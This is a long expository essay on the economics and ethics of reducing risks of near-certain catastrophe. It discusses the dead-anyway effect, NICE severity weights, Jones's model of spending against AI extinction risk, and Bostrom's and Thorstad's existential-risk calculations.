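The paradox arises because cost-benefit analysis adds up money, and a dollar is worth less to someone who will probably be dead. Hammitt and Treich also find that the standard model does not generally favour identified lives. When people learn which of them a safety measure will help, their total willingness to pay falls, since the beneficiaries can offer only their own money.

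### Public money behind a veil of ignorance

Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before they knew their own risk. They borrow the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their place in it.

Suppose a hundred people with equal wealth and no heirs know that one of them will face a 99% risk of death and the others a 1% risk. Once they learn who faces the high risk, each person at low risk would pay $10 to reduce their own risk by one in a million, which amounts to $10 million per death prevented. The person at high risk would pay $990 for the same reduction, because she is 99 times less likely to survive to spend the money. If the government based its spending on these amounts, it would spend up to 99 times as much to prevent her death as to prevent the death of someone at low risk.

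But the government would be spending everyone's money, and most of these taxpayers will survive and still have a use for it. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore multiply each person's willingness to pay by the expected value of a dollar to that person, which removes the dead-anyway effect, and then divide by the average expected value of a dollar across the group. In this example, a dollar's expected value is proportional to the chance of survival, which averages 98%.

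- Person at high risk: $990 × 0.01 / 0.98 = about $10.10
- Each person at low risk: $10 × 0.99 / 0.98 = about $10.10

The corrected amounts are equal. Behind the veil of ignorance, all hundred people would tell the government to buy risk reduction wherever it is cheapest, which also prevents the most deaths for the money. This applies the linear result from expected utility theory to a public budget.

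The argument assumes that people behind this veil care only about their own expected utility, so they are indifferent between one person bearing a 2% risk alone and two people bearing 1% each. Anyone who thinks fairness requires spreading risk will reject this. The veil also favours the rich. If being alive is better with more money, people who do not yet know their wealth would choose to spend more on protecting wealthier lives. Pratt and Zeckhauser accept this conclusion but expect heated debate about it.

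People may also break the agreement once they learn their own circumstances, when patients and their doctors want more treatment than they would have agreed to beforehand. Pratt and Zeckhauser cite a Californian health plan that refused a bone marrow transplant to a woman with advanced breast cancer. Her heirs sued and recovered $89 million.

### Reasons to favour people close to death

Many people feel a duty to save an identifiable person in immediate danger, even when the same money could save more lives elsewhere. Ethicists call this the *rule of rescue*. Hammitt and Treich note that a society may follow it to express compassion and solidarity, and to show that it will not sacrifice a few people for the benefit of many. Critics call the neglect of the unnamed people who die as a result "statistical murder".

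People behind the veil might also prefer to live in a society that does not abandon anyone. The comfort of knowing this would benefit all of them, including those who never need help. It would justify some extra spending on people at high risk, but the amount would depend on how much the comfort is worth, and nothing suggests that it would approach the factor of 99 in the example.

Patients may also value hope. In a survey by Shrime and colleagues that Hammitt describes, people imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of a cure and of avoiding bankruptcy. On average, they valued an increase in the chance of a cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of staying solvent. But these people were not patients, and the dead-anyway effect would lead one to expect such answers about how they would spend their own money. If a treatment gives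 a patient hope that makes her last months better, she gains something even if she dies. Pratt and Zeckhauser's correction would preserve that gain, because it removes only the effect of money being worth less to someone who will probably die and keeps differences in the quality of life.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether new treatments are worth their cost to the health service, gives extra weight to severe disease. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) sets out the rules for measuring severity. NICE compares the QALYs that patients can expect under current care with those that the general population of the same age and sex can expect. The difference is the *absolute shortfall*, and the difference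 as a share of the general population's QALYs is the *proportional shortfall*.

| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 0.85 | less than 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | at least 0.95 | at least 18 QALYs |

If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one. A disease that kills 99% of patients immediately and leaves the rest healthy has a proportional shortfall of 0.99, so its weight is 1.7. A 20-year-old with this disease might have 60 healthy years ahead if they survived. Ignoring the discount NICE applies to later years, raising their chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds 0.6 QALYs, which count as 1.02. Removing a 1% risk of immediate death from a healthy 20-year-old with the same 60 years ahead also adds 0.6 QALYs, but these count as 0.6.

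These weights replaced a rule from 2009 that favoured life-extending treatments for patients with very short life expectancy. According to OHE, a health economics research organisation, British surveys typically found no public support for such a premium. The new weights also partly reflect budget limits. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2025) explains that the new scheme was meant to have the same opportunity cost as the old one, and a later study of public preferences is to check whether the weights fit people's values. The weights are therefore weak evidence of how much priority the public wants to give people near death. But even the highest weight changes the linear result much less than the dead-anyway effect, which can multiply willingness to pay by 99.

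### When everyone faces the same catastrophe

Pratt and Zeckhauser's correction depends on some taxpayers being safer than others. Suppose all hundred people face a 99% risk of death, and each would pay $990 to reduce it by one in a million. The correction multiplies this amount by the person's own chance of survival and divides it by the group's average chance. Both are 0.01, so the result is still $990. Nobody behind the veil could object that the money would be worth more to someone else, because everyone is equally likely to die.

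The dead-anyway effect therefore returns for public spending. It would be wasteful for a government to spend most of a nation's wealth on one doomed patient, but it might be sensible to spend that much on a slim chance of saving the whole nation. This holds only for money that would go to waste if the catastrophe came, and a society often pays for safety years before a danger arrives, when it could still use the money for other things.

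### Jones's estimate for artificial intelligence

Jones applies the value of a statistical life to the risk that advanced AI kills everyone. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), its total annual income, in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%. He concedes that this may not have been the right amount, and builds a model to work out what people should spend if they care only about themselves.

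In the model, a typical person divides her income *y* between consumption and safety spending *x*. After a period of about ten years, the catastrophe either happens or does not. She chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*

where *u* is the utility of consumption during the period, *δ*(*x*) the risk that remains, *V* the utility of the life she will have if she survives (here not the value in dollars), and *β* a discount for the delay. Spending lowers the risk according to

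*δ*(*x*) = *p*(1 − *φ*) + *pφe*^(−*αx*)

Here *φ* is the share of the baseline risk *p* that spending can remove, and *α* measures how quickly spending removes it. Jones assumes that the baseline risk is 1%, that half of it is removable, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, or a quarter of a percentage point. No data support these effectiveness figures, so he tries a wide range.

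Under the model's central assumptions, a society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Baseline risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Baseline risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
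| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Jones also runs 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including baseline risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but zero in a third, mostly because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

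These recommendations seem much too high by Jones's own valuation of life. He values the life a typical person stands to lose at about 120 years of consumption, after allowing for the ten-year wait. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is then worth about 0.4 years of consumption to that person. But spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income, four times as much. The likely reason is that the model counts the benefit of ten years of safety spending but only one year of the lost consumption.

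If the loss counts in all ten years, the best level of spending in the central case is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Some spending is still worthwhile if it works better than Jones assumes. For example, if a year's GDP could eliminate 99% of the removable risk, the best level would be about 2% of GDP a year. Jones's starting point also still holds: removing a 1% risk completely could be worth about 5% of income a year for twenty years. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies governments spending much more against catastrophes than they do now. How much more depends on how far the spending reduces the risk.

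### When spending barely moves a high risk

In Jones's model, the baseline risk affects spending only through the number of percentage points that money can remove. Spending should therefore be the same for a 99% risk and a 2% risk if one point of each is removable. In his table, that spending is 23.2% of GDP a year, which would lower the first risk from 99% to 98.2% and the second from 2% to 1.2%. If the cost is counted in all ten years, spending falls to zero in both cases. If a year's GDP could eliminate 80% of the removable point, spending would be about 3.7% of GDP a year in both cases and would remove a little under half a point.

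The valuation of 120 years of consumption gives a simpler test. Spending is worthwhile, at least at first, if it cuts risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points for each year's GDP spent. A programme that costs 1% of one year's GDP must therefore cut risk by at least about 0.008 percentage points, whether the baseline risk is 2% or 99%. If the best available programme against a 99% threat cuts risk by less than this for its cost, people who care only about their own lives should not pay for it out of present consumption.

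The dead-anyway effect does not affect this test, because people in the model pay by consuming less before the catastrophe, and they feel that loss whether or not they later die. The effect does apply if they pay with money they are keeping for afterwards, such as pension savings. At 99% risk, they have only a 1% chance of enjoying that money, so giving it up is about a hundredth as great a loss as giving up present consumption. To pass the test, the same programme would then need to cut the risk by only about 0.00008 points.

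The dead-anyway effect is strongest when the danger is close and wealth is easy to redirect. The roulette player pays moments before the shot and has no time to spend her money on anything else. With ten years' warning, people who expect to die can use their savings to enjoy the time they have left. Spending on safety then means giving up some of that enjoyment, though the sacrifice shrinks as they run out of things they badly want. A country also cannot easily turn its houses and factories into protection against a new threat.

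## Counting the expected lives saved

Measuring the value of safety by what people would pay brings in their wealth, their heirs and the timing of the payment. It is simpler to count lives. Someone who wants to reduce a threat to everyone could argue as follows:

1. Eight billion people are at risk.
2. An action would cut the risk that they all die by one percentage point.
3. The action therefore saves 80 million lives in expectation.
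4. It therefore matters as much as saving 80 million people for certain.

The *expected lives saved* are the number of people at risk multiplied by the absolute risk reduction, so the third line follows from the first two. The number is the same whether the risk falls from 99% to 98% or from 1% to zero. Eighty million is roughly the population of Germany, and more than the number of people who die worldwide each year. The argument leaves out people who may be born later.

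The second and fourth lines are more doubtful. The second assumes that somebody can estimate such a small change, and the fourth treats a gamble as if its outcome were certain.

### Shared and independent risks

If everyone lives or dies together, the action saves all eight billion people in one of the 100 possible draws from the urn and nobody in the other 99, so it never saves exactly 80 million.

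Suppose instead that everyone has caught a disease that kills 99% of its victims, and that each person's survival is independent of everyone else's. A treatment that lowers each patient's risk of death to 98% would raise the expected number of survivors from 80 million to 160 million. With so many patients, chance variations would almost cancel out, and the number saved would very probably be within 50,000 of 80 million. Each person has the same chance of survival as under the shared threat, but the treatment will almost certainly save tens of millions of people, while the action against the shared threat will probably save no one.

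Expected utility theory implies that a 1% chance of saving all 8 billion people is worth a hundredth as much as saving them for certain. This equals the value of saving 80 million people for certain only if saving a hundred times as many people is exactly a hundred times as good, an assumption about value that the theory does not make.

The figure of 80 million changes if harm is not proportional to the number of deaths. Suppose harm grows with the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.1, so that doubling the deaths more than doubles the harm. The action is then worth as much as preventing a smaller disaster that would certainly have killed about 122 million people. If the power is 0.9, the equivalent is about 48 million.

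### Avoiding catastrophes and spreading risk fairly

Many people want to avoid large disasters and also want to spread risks fairly. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that these aims can conflict. The table shows why with a society of two people, an example that Fishburn (1984) used in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* to compare principles of fairness. The expected number of deaths is one in each row.

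| Arrangement | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is certain to die and Ben is safe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each faces an independent 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin toss decides whether both live or both die | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Someone who cares about fairness will prefer two people each facing an independent 50% risk of death over Anna facing certain death. Suppose she judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, counting one death as a harm of 1 and two deaths as a harm of *h*. The expected harm is 1 if Anna's death is certain and 0.5 + 0.25*h* with the independent risks. The independent risks are better only if *h* is less than 2, so the second death must add less harm than the first.

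Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes will prefer one certain death to a 50% chance of two deaths. If one death counts as a harm of 1 and two deaths together count as *h*, the 50% chance has an expected harm of 0.5*h*, which is worse than 1 only if *h* is more than 2. No value of *h* can satisfy both this person and someone whose preferences require *h* to be 2 or less.

Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent, and *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that this assumption limits the proof's relevance to real catastrophes. If a coin toss decides whether Anna or Ben dies, for example, they have equal risks and can never both die. But a measure based only on the number of deaths gives this the same value as Anna's certain death, since exactly one person dies either way. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney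 and Winkler, 1985) therefore separated the fairness of the process from the fairness of the eventual deaths.

*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports an attempt to find out which aim matters more to people. Respondents chose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a population and an independent risk to each member that would kill one person on average. In a large population, the independent risks would give a 37% chance of no deaths and a 26% chance of two or more. Most people's answers showed an aversion to catastrophe, which favours the certain death. But each person's risk is the same under both options, so the result does not show how people would respond if avoiding a catastrophe meant putting all the risk on one person.

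The conflict hardly matters for the shared threat. With or without the action, everyone faces the same risk and shares the same fate, so fairness gives no reason to discount the action. An aversion to catastrophes makes the action worth more than saving 80 million separate lives.

### Judging prospects before the event or outcomes after it

Ethicists and welfare economists disagree about how to judge risky policies. Some judge a policy by each person's prospects before the event (*ex ante*), and others by how everyone fares in each possible outcome (*ex post*).

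Suppose one policy will give Anna and Ben a welfare of 50 each. Under another, a coin toss will give one of them 90 and the other 15. The coin toss gives each an expected welfare of 52.5, so both prefer it. But however the coin lands, one of them will be badly off, and anyone who gives priority to the worse off will wish that both had 50.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argue that people should decide as they would with full information, so a decision-maker who knows she would prefer the equal outcome however the coin lands should choose it before the toss. Defenders of the *ex ante* approach reply that she would then be overruling both of the people she is trying to help.

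This disagreement depends on some people doing better than others, but under the shared threat either everybody lives or everybody dies. If the action costs nothing, both approaches favour it, since it improves everyone's prospects and makes no outcome worse. If it has a cost, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle doesn't settle whether to take it, because someone who knew which ball would be drawn from the urn would refuse to pay in 99 cases and pay in one. Without that knowledge, she still has to weigh the cases by their probabilities.

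### Objections to adding up lives

The fourth line also assumes that benefits to different people add up. The philosopher John Taurek denied this in 1977. If a drug could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth, he would toss a coin. He argued that each of the five would lose only his or her own life, so nobody would suffer a loss five times as great.

T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* leads to a related objection. On this theory, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people can object to a principle only on behalf of individuals. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, in severe pain, while millions watch a football match. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks the station should free him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint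 as serious as his.

These objections are weak when everyone gains the same small increase in their chance of survival and pays an equal share of the cost. Nobody's interests conflict, so there is no need to add up lives. Each person can ask whether raising her own chance of survival from 1% to 2% is worth her share. The number of people at risk still matters because it affects how much each person pays. An $8 trillion programme would cost $1,000 per person if eight billion people shared it, but $1 million per person if only eight million did.

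Contractualists must also decide whether to assess complaints before or after the event. Johann Frick, who defends assessing them beforehand (*ex ante*), uses the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of no protection. Every child has better prospects with the riskier vaccine, so Frick thinks using it is justifiable to each of them. Judged afterwards, about a thousand children will have died so that the rest could walk normally, whereas the shared threat creates no such group of losers.

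Adding up lives becomes controversial when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. Suppose a hospital patient will die today without an expensive treatment, and the same money could remove a 1% risk of a catastrophe tomorrow that would kill everyone. The treatment would raise her chance of surviving the week from zero to 99%, while removing the risk would raise everyone else's by one percentage point. If only the strongest individual claim counts, the money should go to her, although removing the risk would save 80 million lives in expectation. Frick accepts that contractualism can favour identified people in this way, but he does not think it is the whole of morality.

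If the risk of catastrophe is 99%, however, the patient's claim is no stronger than anyone else's. The treatment would raise her chance of surviving the week only from zero to 1%, since the catastrophe would probably kill her anyway. Spending the money on the shared threat would also raise everyone else's chance by one percentage point. Scanlon allows us to favour the larger group when claims are equally strong, but Taurek would still see no reason to do so. If the catastrophe were years away, the treatment would also give the patient the years before it, and her claim would again be stronger.

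### Estimating a one-point change

Like the 99% baseline, the estimate of a one-point reduction has to rest on models or judgement.

One method is to break the claim into steps. A safety plan might have a 20% chance of adoption, a 10% chance of working against the threat if adopted, and a 50% chance of being needed because nothing else would have worked. Multiplying these gives a risk reduction of one percentage point. If each figure could be half or double that, the reduction could be from 0.125 to 8 points, or from 10 million to 640 million expected lives.

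Another method is to estimate the risk with and without the action and subtract. If each estimate has a typical error of five percentage points and the errors are independent, the difference has a typical error of about seven. In practice, many errors affect both estimates equally and cancel out, so it helps to ask directly what the action would change.

An action can still be worth taking when the error in the estimate is larger than the estimated change. Suppose the action would either lower the risk by five points or raise it by five, starting from 50%. If it has a 60% chance of helping, the average change is a one-point reduction, and the expected number of lives saved is 80 million. If the chance is 50%, the expected number is zero, and if it is 49%, there is an expected loss of eight million lives. A small error in the estimated chance of helping can therefore reverse the advice.

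When the baseline risk of catastrophe is 99%, an action can raise it by at most one percentage point. An action with an even chance of raising the risk to 100% or lowering it to 96% would reduce it by one point on average. At a baseline of 1%, an action can lower the risk by at most one point but could raise it by up to 99. An action that might either help or harm is therefore easier to justify when disaster is nearly certain, but only if the baseline estimate is right. If the true baseline is 50%, a misguided action could do much more harm.

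People who compare many plans will also tend to choose those whose benefits they have overestimated. They can correct for this by combining each estimate with the effect they would expect from a typical plan. Suppose most plans change the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, as often for the worse as for the better. A careful analysis of one plan predicts a one-point reduction, with a typical error of one point. If the plans' true effects and the errors in the analysis both follow bell curves, the best estimate is a reduction of about 0.01 points. The expected number of lives saved falls from 80 million to about 800,000.

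Sometimes people cannot settle on an average for the change in risk. If they can say only that the action could do anything from raising the risk by one percentage point to lowering it by three, then for a population of eight billion, the expected effect could be anything from 80 million lives lost to 240 million saved.

### Judging rescues by proportion

Even when people know how many lives an action would save, they may judge it by the share of the problem it solves. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 54 students to imagine they were officials choosing between aid programmes. Clean water would save 4,500 refugees in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a transport or employment programme, not with each other, and on average favoured the water programme more strongly when it served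 the smaller camp. When the researchers asked them to compare the camps directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger one.

In a second experiment, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They said they would send the plane to small camps in 93% of cases and to large ones in 59%. These results exclude students who wrongly thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

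The experiment also varied how much of each camp's need for clean water other aid already met. In the large camps, the plane raised the share of need met either from 5% to 7% or from 93% to 95%. The first case roughly resembles a slight improvement in a near-certain disaster, and the second a slight improvement in a disaster that people have almost averted. Across all the camps, students rated the plane's help as only slightly more beneficial when other aid already met more of the need (5.73 versus 5.27), and they were about equally willing to send the plane. The number of people at risk had a much larger effect than how close the problem was to a solution.

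Comparing options side by side can weaken the effect. In a third experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students how many lives a medical treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher number for diseases that killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the same students saw the results of three treatments together, most ranked them by the number of lives saved, and only 16% by the proportion saved.

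Baron (1997), in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*, also found that people were less willing to pay for government medical insurance when more patients could not be cured, although the number who could be cured stayed the same. In another experiment, people would pay the same for a risk reduction whether it was described as a percentage or as a number of lives saved, even though they knew that some of the risks were more common than others.

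Some people prefer to save a higher proportion of a group even when this saves fewer lives. In *Proportion Dominance*, Bartels (2006) gave 44 students choices such as saving 225 of 300 people or 230 of 920. When they saw both options together, they leaned towards the higher proportion in 48% of their answers. In his later experiments, most participants agreed on reflection that favouring the higher proportion was a mistake. In *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, Mata (2016) found that students preferred saving 10 people out of 10 to saving 10 out of 100 in 62% of choices. The figure fell to 35% when the alternative was to save 11 out of 100, and those who still chose the smaller group tended to answer faster.

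The effect depends heavily on how people make the comparison. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the two refugee experiments with a total of 4,799 people. Both repetitions of the plane experiment confirmed the original result, but all three repetitions of the experiment with competing programmes found the opposite, a preference for saving the smaller proportion.

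A small cut in the risk of a near-certain disaster may look worthless because people judge it by the proportion of expected deaths it prevents. Cutting the risk from 99% to 98% prevents about 1% of the expected deaths, while cutting it from 1% to zero prevents all of them. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues give a similar example: reducing deaths from 99,000 to 98,000 seems like "a drop in the bucket", while reducing them from 2,000 to 1,000 seems substantial.

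They also cite a study in which people's sense of the size of a war grew roughly with the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32. If people judged expected deaths this way, removing a 1% risk would feel about 70 times as valuable as cutting a 99% risk to 98%. When participants read the same losses as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, which would almost eliminate the difference.

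A threat to everyone may encourage people to think in proportions. Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking*, conclude that proportions influence people more when they see those at risk as a group, and humanity is easy to see as a group when it faces a single danger. However, the experiments with camps and diseases involved rescues that would leave many known people to die. Under a shared threat, the action either saves everyone or makes no difference, so it never saves 80 million people while the rest die.

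## Future generations and dangers that continue

The figure of 80 million expected lives counts only people alive now, but extinction would also prevent all future births. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He believed the difference between the two wars was far greater, because civilisation might last another billion years if humanity survived.

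On the *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, cutting the risk from 99% to 98% is still worth 80 million lives. On the *impersonal view*, which also counts people who may come to exist, the value of that cut depends on how long humanity would last if it survived the present danger.

### Bostrom's estimate

A well-known calculation of the stakes comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which appeared in 2013. It concerns existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The calculation has four steps:

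1. Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time.
2. If each person lives for about a century, there is room for 10^9 × 10^9 / 100 = 10^16 future lives.
3. A millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^−8.
4. Cutting existential risk by that amount is therefore worth 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred times a million.

By the same reasoning, reducing the risk by a full percentage point is worth 10^14 lives, more than a million times the 80 million counted under the person-affecting view. Bostrom considers 10^16 conservative because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers. Including both raises his estimate to 10^52 lives. Whether such numbers can justify acting on tiny probabilities is a separate dispute.

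He concludes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should usually follow a rule he calls *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. But 10^16 is the number of people who could live if humanity lasted the full billion years, which surviving one danger does not guarantee.

### Thorstad's simple model

The philosopher David Thorstad opens *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* with Bostrom's claim and argues that such estimates are inflated. His main reply uses a simple model, which he credits in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. *High risk, low reward* develops the argument further.

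Let *v* be the value of a century of human existence, and let *r* now stand for the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 0.1% a century, the future is worth 999*v*. At 20% it is worth only 4*v*, and at 99% about 0.01*v*.

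Now suppose an action lowers the risk in this century alone. If humanity survives the century, it gains *v* and then faces a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together make *v*/*r*. The value of the action follows from this:

- An absolute cut of *f* raises the chance of getting *v*/*r* by *f*, so it is worth *fv*/*r*.
- A relative cut of *f* is an absolute cut of *fr*, so it is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

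Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 2%, 0.05*v* if it is 20% and about 0.01*v* if it is 99%. In this model, a higher risk makes each percentage point of reduction less valuable, although people usually stress how high a risk is to show that reducing it is important.

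This is consistent with the linear result, because survival itself is worth less in a world where it will probably not last.

This greatly reduces Bostrom's figure. With a billion people living for a century each, *v* is a billion lives. If the risk is 20% in every century, surviving this one is worth five billion lives, and reducing this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 50 lives instead of 100 million. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth only *v*.

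### Growing value and lasting protection

Later centuries may be worth more than this one if they hold more people or better lives. *High risk, low reward* therefore lets the value of a century grow over time. The tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first if growth is linear, a hundred times as much if it is quadratic, and a thousand times as much if it is cubic. Growth might be cubic if humanity spread through space in every direction at a steady speed.

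The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its level. The column for a 99% risk applies Thorstad's formulas to a case he does not calculate.

| Growth in value | Value of a relative cut *f* | 99% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *fv* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | *fv*/*r* | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
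| Quadratic | *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² | 0.1*v* | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic | *fv*(*r*² − 6*r* + 6)/*r*³ | 0.11*v* | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Cutting a 99% risk by a tenth lowers it by almost ten percentage points, while cutting a 0.02% risk by a tenth lowers it by only 0.002 points. The smaller cut is still worth far more whenever later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones. When the risk is 99% a century, that growth in value makes almost no difference, because humanity is very unlikely to survive to the better centuries.

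Exponential growth can make the expected value infinite. At a 20% risk per century, this happens if each century is at least 25% more valuable than the one before. At a 99% risk, each century would have to be at least a hundred times as valuable as the one before. Thorstad thinks endless exponential growth is implausible, because income per person growing at 2.1% a year would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

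The number of people may also shrink. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper on mistakes in moral mathematics, one mistake is to assume that the population will fill whatever space is available. Most demographers expect it to start falling by about 2100, perhaps permanently. The economists Geruso and Spears estimate that at most about 30 billion people will live in future, even with no danger of extinction and with fertility at the top of the range they consider. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at most about 300 future lives. These forecasts extend much further ahead than any that have been tested, and groups with high fertility might reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children often do not keep their parents' norms about family size.

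Even if civilisation spreads through space, the case for reducing existential risk still depends on how high that risk remains. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that expands in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, reducing existential risk does more good than a near-term intervention only if the risk stays below about 1.34% a century. If settlers spend a thousand years on each planet before moving on, the limit falls to about 0.145%.

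A more durable safety measure would help, but less than one might expect. If an action cuts the risk by a share *f* in every century, its value in the simple model is *fv*/((1 − *f*)*r*). When the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth about 0.56*v*, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*. Lowering a 99% risk to 98% in every century is worth 0.0103*v*, hardly more than the 0.0101*v* from lowering it in this century alone.

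### Dangers that pass and dangers that return

So far, we have assumed that every century is as dangerous as this one. Suppose instead that the risk of catastrophe this century is 99%, but that later centuries may be safer. How valuable would it be to cut this century's risk to 98%?

- If the risk is also 99% in every later century, surviving this one is worth *v*/0.99, and the cut is worth about 0.01*v*.
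- If the risk is 0.1% in every later century, surviving this one is worth *v*/0.001, or 1,000*v*, and the cut is worth 10*v*.

If an equally deadly danger returns every century, the same percentage-point reduction in risk is worth 0.01*v*, or 80 million lives if *v* represents eight billion. If the danger passes, the reduction is worth 10*v*, or 80 billion lives, about a thousand times as much. So when the danger keeps returning, counting future generations adds almost nothing to the 80 million expected lives saved among people alive today.

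If the risk in each later century is 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 10*v* whether it starts at 99% or 2%. A high risk now makes that cut less valuable only if it is evidence of high risk later. An asteroid on course for Earth is almost no evidence that another will come in the next century. But if the risk is 99% because small groups can build a weapon that would kill everyone, later groups will probably be able to build it too.

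The danger might also last for several centuries and then pass. The table gives the value of a one-point cut this century if the risk eventually falls to 0.1%.

| Length of the dangerous period | 20% risk during the period | 99% risk during the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10*v* | 10*v* |
| 2 centuries | 8*v* | 0.11*v* |
| 5 centuries | 4.1*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 10 centuries | 1.4*v* | 0.01*v* |
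| 20 centuries | 0.19*v* | 0.01*v* |

A few more dangerous centuries leave much of the value of reducing risk now intact if the risk in each is 20%. But if the risk is 99%, even one more such century removes almost all of that value, because humanity would have only a 1% chance of surviving it too.

*High risk, low reward* illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life will probably follow, she should go to great lengths to survive. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and should try to enjoy the days she has.

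A century is a coarse unit for such calculations, since a treaty or a law may reduce risk for only a few years. Muñoz Morán's *Technical Report* extends the model to risks that change from year to year and measures that last for any length of time. In one of its examples, the annual risk is 0.2229% for the first 100 years, or about 20% over the century, and 0.01% after that. If the world lasts for at most 10,000 years, the gain from halving the risk for the next five years works out to about 29 years' worth of value. It would be only about 2.5 years' worth if the annual risk never fell.

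Bostrom's calculation needs a much safer future than any of these. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a risk of about seven in 100 million per century. The *Summary* of Thorstad's paper describes a related mistake, which is to use the cumulative risk over the whole billion years to evaluate an action that affects only near-term risk. Cutting the cumulative risk by even 10^−8 must leave humanity with at least a 10^−8 chance of surviving all ten million centuries. That requires an average risk of less than about two in a million per century, whereas Ord puts the risk over the next century at one in six.

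Bostrom can reply that he expects most of the danger to come from new technologies in the next century or so, and that natural risks are very small. But even small risks add up over a billion years. Ord estimates natural risk at one in 10,000 per century. If humanity faced only that risk after this century, it would last about a million years on average. Reducing the risk this century by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth about 100,000 lives, which is still a large number but a thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

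### The time of perils

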